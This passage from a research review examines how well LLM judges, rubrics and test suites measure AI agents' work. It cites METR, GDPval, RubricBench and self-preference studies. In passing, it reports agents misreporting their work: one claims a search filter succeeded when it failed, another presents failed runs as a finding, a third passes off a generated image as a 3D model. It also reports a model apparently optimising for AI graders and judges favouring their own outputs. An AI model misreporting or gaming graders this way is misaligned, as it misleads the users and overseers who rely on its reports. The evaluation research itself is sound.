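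The annotators labelled each run twice, before and after reading the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons. The kappas above use the second labels. Against the first labels, the verifier's kappa for outcomes was only 0.39, well below the 0.57 between two annotators. The paper's claim that the verifier agrees with people as often as they agree with each other is therefore true for outcomes only after people have read the verifier's output. For process scores, where people agree less (0.36 to 0.45), the claim is true even with the first labels (0.43).

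The annotators revised 34 outcome judgements, 31 of them from success to failure, and they may have had good reasons. In one run, the worker had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the right filters, and an annotator was inclined to trust the result until they read in the verifier's explanation that the same list included a cheaper car. In cases like this, the second label is more accurate. But the annotators may also have deferred to a detailed explanation, and they did not see the other two judges' explanations, so the second labels favour the Universal Verifier.

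Browserbase also has a commercial interest in the result. One of its employees is an author of the paper, and Browserbase's *building verifiers for computer use agents* advertises an evaluator based on the Universal Verifier. A test would be more convincing if an unconnected group ran it and annotators assigned the labels without seeing any judge's output.

### Rubrics with the same model

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of a checklist. It compares several judges, all using Gemini 3 Flash, on recordings of computer tasks. One judge read the recording and gave a verdict. Another, CUAJudge, first derived key points from the task and then checked them against a sample of screenshots. CUAJudge's balanced accuracy was higher than the first judge's by 4.5 points on OSWorld, 2.0 on WebArena and 1.1 on AndroidWorld, but lower by 0.5 on a mixed set of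 human-labelled recordings and by 2.3 on the hardest of those. The judges also saw different screenshots, so these small differences may not be due to the checklist.

VeriCUA writes its criteria after inspecting the application or the recording, whereas the Universal Verifier writes them from the request alone. A verifier cannot tell from a request to save a note, for instance, where the application stores notes, so a rubric based only on the request may name the wrong place. To avoid fitting the standard to the worker's behaviour, VeriCUA requires every mandatory criterion to follow from the request and uses the inspection only to interpret the request and find evidence. Its balanced accuracy was 1.3 to 3.5 points above the best alternative on each of the five sets. VeriCUA also inspects the evidence over several passes, which probably explains part of the gain.

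Rubrics may help more with finished reports than with the steps that led to them. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on research agents' work to which the researchers had added errors. Every model was better at detecting errors in the outcome when it had a rubric. The largest gain was 33.7 points, for Gemini 3.1 Pro when it judged the report in small pieces. Results were mixed for errors in the process, which require a judge to follow reasoning and evidence across many steps.

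### When the fixed standard is a program

Many web-agent benchmarks use rules hand-coded for each task. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared such rules with model judges that had no task-specific rubric. Six experts labelled 1,302 trajectories by four agents on five benchmarks. The results are summarised as precision, the share of passed trajectories that were successful, and recall, the share of successful trajectories that the judge passed.

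The rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%, so they rejected almost half of the successful work. One task was to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepted only the exact text "Acadia National Park", so it failed an answer that named the right park in a full sentence. Other rules can fail a worker that finds a different but valid item.

The model judges had the opposite problem of passing work that had failed. The most precise one, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of only 69.8%, with a recall of 83.1%. In one case, the user asked the worker to buy a box of cereal. The worker put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge described the cereal as purchased. In another, the worker failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted this claim.

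Precision depends on how many of the trajectories are successful, so it is not the same as the false positive rate. If P is precision, R is recall and π is the share of trajectories that are successful,

false positive rate = R · π · (1 − P) / (P · (1 − π)).

Rosset and colleagues report that the experts marked 356 of the 1,302 trajectories as successful, so π is about 0.27. Given that value, the rules passed about 4% of the failures and the GPT-4o judge passed about 14%. The judge still had higher balanced accuracy, about 85% compared with 76% for the rules, because it passed many more of the successes. The rules would still suit a developer who collects successful runs as training examples and can tolerate discarding some good ones.

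The errors also affected the ranking of the workers. The table gives success rates on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites.

| Worker | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Hand-coded rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge and the rules both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts put it 9 points below.

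A rubric that a model applies could avoid both kinds of error. A model can recognise "Acadia National Park" inside a sentence, and a criterion such as "the worker placed the order" would direct it to check for the missing purchase. AgentRewardBench did not test a model with such a rubric, and its judges are models from early 2025.

Its expert labels are also open to dispute. Rosset and colleagues applied their own stricter guidelines to 30 trajectories that the experts had marked as successful, and judged that 8 had failed. In one, the task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the worker chose a phone screenshot. Some of the disagreement between any judge and the experts may therefore reflect how strict the experts were.

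### Who should write the rubric?

The clearest experiments on how much it matters who writes the rubric use chat answers instead of agents' work. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers, each with one answer that people had preferred. The same judge then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with one written by experts. Both the judge and the experts saw only the request when they wrote their rubrics. The table gives the share of pairs where the judge chose the answer people preferred. Guessing would give 50%.

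| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Expert rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The expert rubrics raised these judges' accuracy by 22 to 28 points compared with the judges' own rubrics. Gains this large are unlikely on ordinary work, because the researchers chose pairs that mislead judges, such as those where the worse answer is longer or better formatted. This choice of pairs also explains how some judges did worse than guessing.

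The models often wrote the wrong criteria. Across five methods of generating rubrics, the models recovered 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they wrote matched nothing in the expert rubric. In one example, a user asked for Java code that would convert every possible SQL query for use with MongoDB. The expert rubric required the answer to acknowledge that covering all cases was unrealistic. The model's rubric required particular programming libraries and complete coverage, so the judge preferred an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything over one that acknowledged its limits.

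Generating more rubrics did not make GPT-4o mini more accurate. Its accuracy was 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% accuracy with just two criteria from the expert rubric, and 85.3% with eight. A developer with little expert time would therefore do better to ask an expert for two or three essential requirements than to have a model write a long list.

A poor rubric can also be worse than none. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, had GPT-4o choose between answers on JudgeBench. The model chose correctly 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% with criteria it wrote from the request alone. Ties may explain some of the loss, since two answers that meet the same criteria get the same total. Accuracy fell further for Llama 3.1 405B, from 57.4% to 41.5%.

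GPT-4o reached 66.8% when it could read eight sample answers before writing its criteria. It reached 73.3% when the researchers also split criteria that three or more of the samples satisfied, removed misleading and redundant ones, and gave less weight to those that overlapped. On a larger set of human preferences, GPT-4o reached 67.1% without a rubric, 64.7% with sample answers alone, and 73.7% with the full procedure.

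These results can be reconciled with the Universal Verifier's rule of writing criteria before seeing the work. Shen and colleagues generated separate sample answers, so the rubric's author could learn how answers to the request tend to vary without tailoring the criteria to the answers being graded. A developer can do the same for an agent by showing the author a few trial runs and then grading different ones, as *Mind2Web 2* did.

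Criteria from a model can come close to an expert's if the model learns what separates good work from bad. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of answers to a model, told it which answer people had preferred, and asked for a criterion that would tell the two apart. They collected the criteria, gave each a weight, and trained a small program to pick six for each new request. They then looked for pairs that the criteria ranked wrongly or got right only narrowly, and added criteria for those.

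GPT-OSS-120B was right on 59.0% of RubricBench pairs when it wrote its own rubric for each request, 82.8% with the learned criteria and 83.1% with the expert ones. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, scored 61.1% without a rubric and 60.3% with its own. The learned criteria still trailed the expert ones on safety questions, 83.8% to 92.5%. They also required more than 36,000 human preferences, which few developers have for their own agents. Some RubricBench pairs come from the same collection as the training data. The researchers removed overlapping examples, but the two sets may still reflect similar preferences.

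*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) found that judges told good medical answers from bad ones more reliably with physicians' criteria for the specific question than with general criteria or none. Judges often marked the general criteria as satisfied by both answers, which produced ties. The test was fairly easy, because physicians wrote the good answers and a model wrote the bad ones to satisfy criteria for unrelated questions. When a model had to write the criteria, seeing physicians' rubrics for similar questions helped. Experts may therefore not have to write a new rubric for every task if earlier ones can serve as examples.

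The content of a rubric can matter more than its format or the choice of judge. In one test in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a Claude Sonnet judge assessed reports using either six handwritten checks or twelve generated ones.

| Rubric | Correct reports passed | Flawed reports caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six handwritten checks | 95.8% | 100% | 97.9% |
| Twelve generated checks | 4.2% | 100% | 52.1% |

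Both rubrics caught every flaw, so a developer who tested them only on flawed reports would have thought them equally good. The results changed little when the checks were presented as a paragraph, when each check was scored from 1 to 5, or when Haiku or Opus was the judge. The choice of model mattered much more when the judge had only a general scale from 1 to 5 and a report needed a 5 to pass. Haiku then passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. Specific criteria made the judges agree with each other, even when the criteria were bad.

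*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a program can predict a judge's verdicts better than chance from the text of the criteria, without seeing the answer. This does not prove that the wording biases the judge. Some requirements are harder to meet than others, so their text would help predict even a perfect judge's verdicts.

### Can an AI agent design the verifier?

In the Universal Verifier, a model writes the criteria by following instructions that a person wrote. The system has about 2,000 lines of prompts, which the paper's first author refined over 32 experiments in three weeks. Given those instructions, the choice of model to write the rubric made little difference. When GPT-4o scored with a rubric written by GPT-5.2 instead of its own, its outcome kappa went from 0.53 to 0.54. For the other models, the change was between −0.02 and +0.07, about what chance could produce.

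Rosset and colleagues then tested whether an AI agent could do the expert's part. They gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, the design principles and the verifier's code, but replaced all the prompts with placeholders. The agent repeatedly revised the prompts and measured the verifier's agreement with the human labels. It had to raise the outcome kappa without raising the false positive rate, and a second agent checked that the first did not copy test examples into the prompts.

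In about a day, the agent reached a kappa of about 0.55, compared with about 0.7 for the expert. The paper describes this as 70% of the expert's quality in 5% of the time, although the ratio of the two kappas is closer to 80%. The agent tended to adjust thresholds or tighten the wording for individual failures, while the expert looked for what many failures had in common. For example, after the verifier failed runs over trivial faults, such as an unsupported remark that most Coursera courses are free to audit, the expert added a general rule to separate minor faults from critical ones. The agent started with the expert's principles, so the test does not show how well it would have done without them. A newer model might do better.

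The agent did better when it started from the expert's finished prompts, and its best result exceeded the expert's. Its most useful change was to give the rubric score to the model that decides the outcome. If the score was at least 95%, that model had to name a specific critical problem before it could fail the run. Some of the improvement was probably luck, because kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 when the researchers repeated the test with identical prompts. The expert and the agent also tuned the verifier on the same 140 runs used to measure it, so neither's best result is a reliable guide to how the verifier would do on new work.

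## Do the scores track what experts and users value?

A judge can apply every criterion as a person would and still give high marks to work that users don't value. Suppose a rubric for a chart requires only correct figures and labelled axes. A judge would correctly pass a chart that meets both requirements, even if it is so crowded that readers can't find its main point. A more accurate judge would give the same score, because the rubric doesn't check whether the chart is easy to read.

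Testing the judge and testing the criteria require different experiments. To test the judge, a developer has people apply the same criteria to the same work. To test the criteria, the developer has to ask experts or users whether they would accept the work, and let them reject it for reasons outside the rubric.

### Code that passes its tests

Software is a good place to study faulty criteria because running a test suite requires no interpretation of its criteria. If a patch (a proposed code change) passes the tests but an expert has good reason to reject it, the tests left something out.

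METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, ran this comparison on SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. Maintainers decide which changes enter an open-source project. These four reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 issues. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They reviewed on GitHub much as they normally would, but could not run the projects' automatic checks. METR also told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

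The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points, and the published counts imply that maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the passing patches.

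The adjustment treats maintainers' rejections of old human patches as noise that affects agents' patches equally, which may not be quite right because a project's standards change over the years. But the result doesn't depend on picky merge decisions. When METR counted any patch that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the agents' scores were still roughly half of what the tests showed.

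Some rejections concerned quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. In more serious cases, the patch broke other code, or it did not fix the issue at all, even though it had passed the tests.

The tests also misrepresented the differences between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 issues and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but the share that maintainers would merge hardly rose, because many of the additional passes had poor code quality. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on nearly the same number of issues (61 and 63), but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

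METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. Better instructions might also remove many of the stylistic faults, and the newest model in the study is more than a year old.

A smaller METR study in 2025 compared tests with code review on 18 tasks. It covered one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the code. The human solutions to its tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 sample. The 2026 study has better reviewers and more data, but it mostly covers small fixes, so its 24-point gap may not apply to large changes.

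Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that the tests in a project's history often check for one specific change, so they can reject a different solution that also works. But when maintainers reviewed 31 patches for METR that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, they found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. Those issues came from SWE-bench Verified, though, which had already been screened for tests that reject valid fixes, and a developer's own test suite may not have been.

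### Professional work compared blind

Most professional work has no test suite. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) mainly measures quality by asking professionals which of several deliverables is best, rather than by applying written criteria. OpenAI's benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

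For the 220 tasks OpenAI published, experts in the relevant occupation read the request and its reference files, then ranked unlabelled deliverables from models and a human professional. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, was ranked at least as high as the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. The blinding was imperfect because model outputs have recognisable features and Grok's sometimes mentioned Grok by name.

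The experts cared about appearance as well as content. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Prompting it to check its work, including how each page looked, removed the squares and raised its win rate by 5 points. A rubric that covered only facts and calculations would have shown neither the problem nor the improvement.

The researchers also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It can open the deliverables and run Python, so it is an evaluator agent, and it compares them without a task-specific rubric. To measure agreement, they scored each comparison 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if it preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. If H is the expert's score and A the grader's, agreement is the average of

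1 − |H − A|.

The grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time on this measure, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The gap looks small partly because even a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%.

A simple model gives a better idea of how far the grader falls short. Ignore ties, and suppose that each comparison has a right answer, which every expert finds independently with probability a. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

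a² + (1 − a)² = 0.708,

which gives a ≈ 0.82. If the grader is right with probability g, its agreement with an expert is

ag + (1 − a)(1 − g) = 0.657,

which gives g ≈ 0.74. On these assumptions the grader is 8 points less accurate than a single expert, and even a perfect grader would agree with one expert only 82% of the time.

The 65.7% also excludes 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader often could not handle because, for example, they required internet access or software in a language other than Python. On the remaining tasks, the grader agreed less with experts when it assessed strong OpenAI models, perhaps because it favoured work from its own model family. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and do not consider the grader a full substitute for them.

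Automated grading of these tasks has continued with GDPval-AA, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis that uses a model as the judge to rank newer models. METR suspects that its warning against treating scores as a measure of real-world usefulness also applies to GDPval-AA.

### A judge that met better workers

A grader that agreed with people about last year's models may not agree with them about this year's. The clearest evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each agent's deliverable with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept the agent's work.

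Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace these evaluators with an agent that opens and inspects both deliverables in real applications. The researchers used work by four earlier models to set the agent's pass threshold so that its overall acceptance rate matched the human rate of 3.3%. They then applied the agent to two models that had not been used to set the threshold.

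| Worker | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

These figures imply that the same judge, with the same threshold, was several times more likely to pass unacceptable work from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 than from the earlier models. Even if it passed every acceptable deliverable from GPT-5.5, it must also have passed at least about 12% of the unacceptable ones to reach its overall pass rate of 17.9%. For Opus 4.8 the minimum is about 11%. It cannot have passed more than about 3% of the unacceptable work from the earlier models.

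One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. The render looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model was untextured and malformed. A judge has to open the project in 3D software and examine the geometry to discover this. The Center for AI Safety argues that judges and the workers they grade lack the same software skills. Newer workers may also be better at producing files that look finished, which would raise the false positive rate even if the judge's skills stayed the same.

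The judge still ranked the models fairly well, with a rank correlation with human evaluators of 0.90, where 1 means the same order. It scored both newer models far above the older ones, but it distinguished less between the two newer models, scoring them 0.9 points apart compared with 2.1 points for the human evaluators.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested models on the work its employees do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports on an October round with five categories of tasks, including graphic design and research planning. The rubric contained what Epoch would expect of an employee, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every output.

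Models may be satisfying the easier criteria, so an average of 65% does not mean that two thirds of the job is done. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A report like that could satisfy many criteria for method and presentation even though its main conclusion was wrong.

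The average also doesn't estimate how much of Epoch's work AI can do, because it covers only tasks that models still fail. The researchers dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, again graded by hand against the standard for employees. No model met that standard on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

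In October, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had equal hand-graded averages. Their index scores were also close, at 166 and 164 respectively, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Models with nearly equal index scores therefore did equally well at Epoch's work in one month and differed by 17 points in the next. The index can also hide differences between fields. Fable 5.1 scored lower overall but led on software engineering, 167 to 164.

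Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. If Epoch had used them as graders, they could have ranked the worse deliverable first. This bias is more serious than an occasional misread criterion because it would push many verdicts in the same direction.

Epoch's tasks come from one employer, and a different set of tasks can reverse the ranking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, though they called it bad at software engineering. The two results are compatible, because a model can be better than another at chip design but worse at planning Epoch's research. Neither ranking is enough for a developer with a different kind of work to choose a model.

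GPT-6.2 Astra's results may also vary so much because the model is very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) sees the model this way in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, based on an impression from use rather than a measurement. If he is right, automated scores would overstate this model's quality more than its competitors'.

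### Experts disagree too

One reply is that human judgments are also inconsistent. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had previously merged. Experts in GDPval agreed with each other only 71% of the time. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave other experts the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of the new ratings preferred GPT-5's version. No grader could agree with all of these people, so one that agrees with experts 66% of the time may have little room to improve on that measure.

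The reply is sound for single verdicts, and a developer shouldn't treat one expert's opinion as the truth. It is weaker for averages, because random disagreements largely cancel out. GDPval collected nine comparisons per task for each AI model, or 1,980 across its 220 tasks. In the simple model above, where each expert is right 82% of the time, a majority of three would be right about 92% of the time.

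Averaging doesn't remove a consistent error, such as a judge's failure to tell a real 3D model from a generated picture. METR's 24-point gap also remained after METR allowed for inconsistency among maintainers.

Some disagreement reflects different preferences rather than error. Two clients may want different things from the same brief, and averaging their opinions produces a score that fits neither. A developer whose agent serves one kind of user should get gold labels from those users, even if a broader panel would be easier to recruit.

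The question experts are asked also matters. In the re-examination of GPT-5's losses, nearly half of the ratings were for work that was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% were for bad or catastrophic work, with catastrophic work accounting for about 3% of all ratings. A client with a tight deadline might be happy to use the acceptable work, even though GDPval counts it as a loss. Asking which work is better is suitable for comparing systems, but deciding whether to release an agent requires asking whether its work is good enough to use.

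### When a ranking survives the judge's errors

A flawed score can still rank systems correctly, as the freelance judge's scores mostly did. Whether the ranking is correct depends on the judge making the same errors on every system.

Suppose 60% of worker A's results are good and 50% of worker B's are. A judge passes 90% of good results and 20% of bad ones. A scores 62% and B scores 55%, so the judge ranks them correctly, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7, as Collot and colleagues' formula predicts. If B's failures look more convincing and the judge passes 40% of them, B scores 65% and ranks above A.

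| | Truly good | Good results passed | Bad results passed | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 60% | 90% | 20% | 62% |
| Worker B, same errors | 50% | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Worker B, convincing failures | 50% | 90% | 40% | 65% |

In the last row, the worse worker, B, scores higher than A. This happens whenever the judge passes more than 34% of B's failures. The freelance judge's false positive rate differed by about 9 points or more between older and newer models, so the rate can vary enough between workers to matter when the true gap is small. Those errors happened to favour the models that really were better, but in AgentRewardBench the GPT-4o judge's errors placed Qwen2.5-VL above a better worker.

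Even with equal error rates, a small test can rank the workers in the wrong order, because chance can more easily reverse a narrower gap. If each worker attempts 100 separate tasks, B would come out ahead about 8% of the time with perfect grading and about 16% of the time with the judge that has the same error rates for both workers. Giving both workers the same tasks usually reduces this risk, since neither can get an easier set.

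Better judging won't fix a ranking if the criteria omit the quality on which the agents being scored differ. For example, test suites gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly the same result because the tests did not measure code quality. A developer can check for such omissions by having experts compare some of the work without the rubric and looking for cases where they strongly prefer the lower-scoring result.

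Even a correct ranking may not be enough to decide whether to use an agent. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time an expert needs when they try a model first, review its output, and do the task themselves if the output isn't good enough:

T = M + R + (1 − w)H.

On average, reviewing the model's output took 109 minutes and an expert working alone would need 404 minutes, while the model worked for only a few minutes. Trying the model therefore saves time only if its win rate is above roughly 109/404, or 27%. The real break-even point is probably lower, since experts could use some of the outputs that lose to a professional's version.

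GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, and experts worked 1.12 times as fast when they tried it first. When they first tried GPT-4o, which won 12.5%, they worked at only 0.87 times their normal speed. A judge that nearly tripled GPT-4o's win rate, as the freelance judge did with GPT-5.5's acceptance rate, would put it at about 36%. That judge could still rank GPT-4o last, but a manager who relied on the 36% figure would expect GPT-4o to save time when it actually slows experts down.

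## Should the evaluator be a different model, and should it see the worker's reasoning?

A judge's errors can favour one worker over another, most obviously when the judge and the worker are the same model or closely related models. A developer can separate the two by running the judge in a fresh context, using another model from the same company, or using a model from a different company. The developer also has to decide how much of the worker's trajectory to show the judge, because the trajectory contains both evidence of what the worker did and the worker's own account of it.

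### Three degrees of separation

| The judge is | What the separation removes | Shared errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| The same model in a fresh context | The conversation in which the model produced the work | Gaps in knowledge, misreadings of the request, taste in style |
| Another model from the same company | Some errors specific to one model | Errors from similar training data and methods |
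| A model from another company | Some errors specific to one company's training | Errors common to most capable models |

A fresh context helps because models rate work more leniently when it appears as their own turn in the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for SWE-bench issues and rate whether the patches were correct. They scored the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new context, 0.92 in a later turn of the same conversation, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single turn. Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect by itself. The bias was weaker when the work came from another model or a person, so a developer who tests a self-checking agent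 on stored examples may overestimate how well it judges its own work.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found much less benefit. Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reported that models find more errors in a fresh session, but after Song excluded a run of uncertain provenance, the F1 scores were 28.6% for a fresh session and 27.1% for the original one, a difference that could be chance. Claude Opus 4.6 had planted the errors in separate sessions after producing the work, so a reviewer in the original conversation had no mistake of its own to defend. Khullar and colleagues' result is the better guide to how a model judges its own failures.

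Using a different model from the worker's family as the evaluator helps somewhat, and using one from another family helps more. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on problems with known answers in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. Their measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. Suppose a worker is right 60% of the time, and an evaluator accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If the evaluator instead accepts 60% of the wrong answers because they resemble its own answers, the gain is only 9 points.

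For the strongest reasoning models in that study, the gain was minimal on their own answers, larger on answers from other models in the same family, and largest on answers from other families. Shared mistakes may not be the only reason, because the Qwen3 models in this group already checked their work while solving the problem in 96% of their outputs, which leaves less for a second check to find. The models in the study had at most 72 billion parameters, and the tasks were puzzles, mathematics and factual questions, not agents' work.

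A different company's model can still be a worse judge if it is weaker. On Song's 150 planted errors, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0%, against 28.6% for Opus 4.6 in a fresh session. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%, which was not significantly above Opus. GPT-5.4 did better on documents (42.1% against 24.5%), and Opus did better on code (40.7% against 37.2%). The study is small, and its scoring may have put Opus at a disadvantage because a program matched the reviews to Korean error descriptions, but many of the Opus reviews were in English.

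### Do explicit criteria prevent self-preference?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own work. A written criterion should leave less room for it, but Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found it even where a program could verify every criterion. They tested twelve judges and calculated

R = (false positive rate on the judge's own work) / (average false positive rate on unrelated models' work).

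A value of 1 means no self-preference. IFEval tests simple instructions, such as avoiding commas. For LiveCodeBench's programming problems, the judge had to read the code and decide whether it would pass a given test. HealthBench uses physicians' criteria for medical chats. The table gives R for five judges, with one column for work by other models in the judge's family.

| Judge | IFEval, own work | LiveCodeBench, own work | LiveCodeBench, relatives' work | HealthBench, own work |
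|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 11.91 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 8.95 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 1.62 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 1.20 | 0.71 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 looks worse than it is. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench, at 97%, and a ratio can be high even when both rates are low. A rise from 0.5% to 10%, for example, would also give a ratio of 20. A strong model's failures may also be harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only code that was about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of four groups, but GPT-OSS-120B's fell to about 1 in the hardest group. Most of the IFEval ratios could be due to chance. The LiveCodeBench bias would disappear if the judge could run the tests, since it would no longer have to guess.

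Self-preference also changed overall scores. On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself 4 to 5 points out of 100 more than its general strictness would predict. The reference was a majority vote of five models from different families, not human judgment, so some of that bonus could be real quality that the five models missed.

On IFEval, judges showed much stronger self-preference when asked which of two answers was better than when they used written criteria. Self-preference was about the same whether they marked the criteria one by one or gave a single overall score.

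Judges of agents' work show the same tendency. In *GAUGE* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 rated Claude agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and its margin over GPT-5.5 was 0.75 points greater for Claude agents than for other agents on a seven-point scale. This difference alone can't show which judge was biased, because it would also appear if GPT-5.5 underrated Claude agents. The two judges still ranked the agents in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), each of four judges favoured agents from its own family when grading how they handled complaints. GPT-5 showed the least favouritism there, but it had the highest ratio of any judge for its own work in all three of Pombal and colleagues' tests, so a developer can't assume that a judge with little self-preference on one task will have little on another.

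Self-preference may partly be a preference for a certain style. *Style, Not Self* (2026) had models choose between two solutions to short programming problems. When only one solution had a docstring, a short description of what the code does, Claude chose it 84% of the time. After standardising the code's surface features, the researchers found no significant self-preference. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) had a Claude model and GPT-5 grade the same 30 coding runs. One judge was more lenient overall, but the study found no evidence that either favoured its own model family. With so few runs, it could easily have missed a modest bias. Standardising code before judging it is an easy precaution, but it is unsuitable when a criterion concerns the documentation.

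### Errors that models from different companies share

A judge from another company may make the same mistakes as the worker, even if it doesn't recognise the worker's style. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

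Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. When the judge's own answer was wrong, it passed workers that made the same mistake and failed workers that answered correctly. It therefore overrated workers weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated stronger ones. That is a reason to use the strongest available judge, even though the strongest models share more errors.

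Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that make similar mistakes. Their similarity measure, CAPA, has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

κₚ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the average probability that the two models give the same answer to a question. The chance term c_exp is what independent models of the same accuracy would reach. For questions with n options and models that put average probabilities a₁ and a₂ on the right answer,

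c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1).

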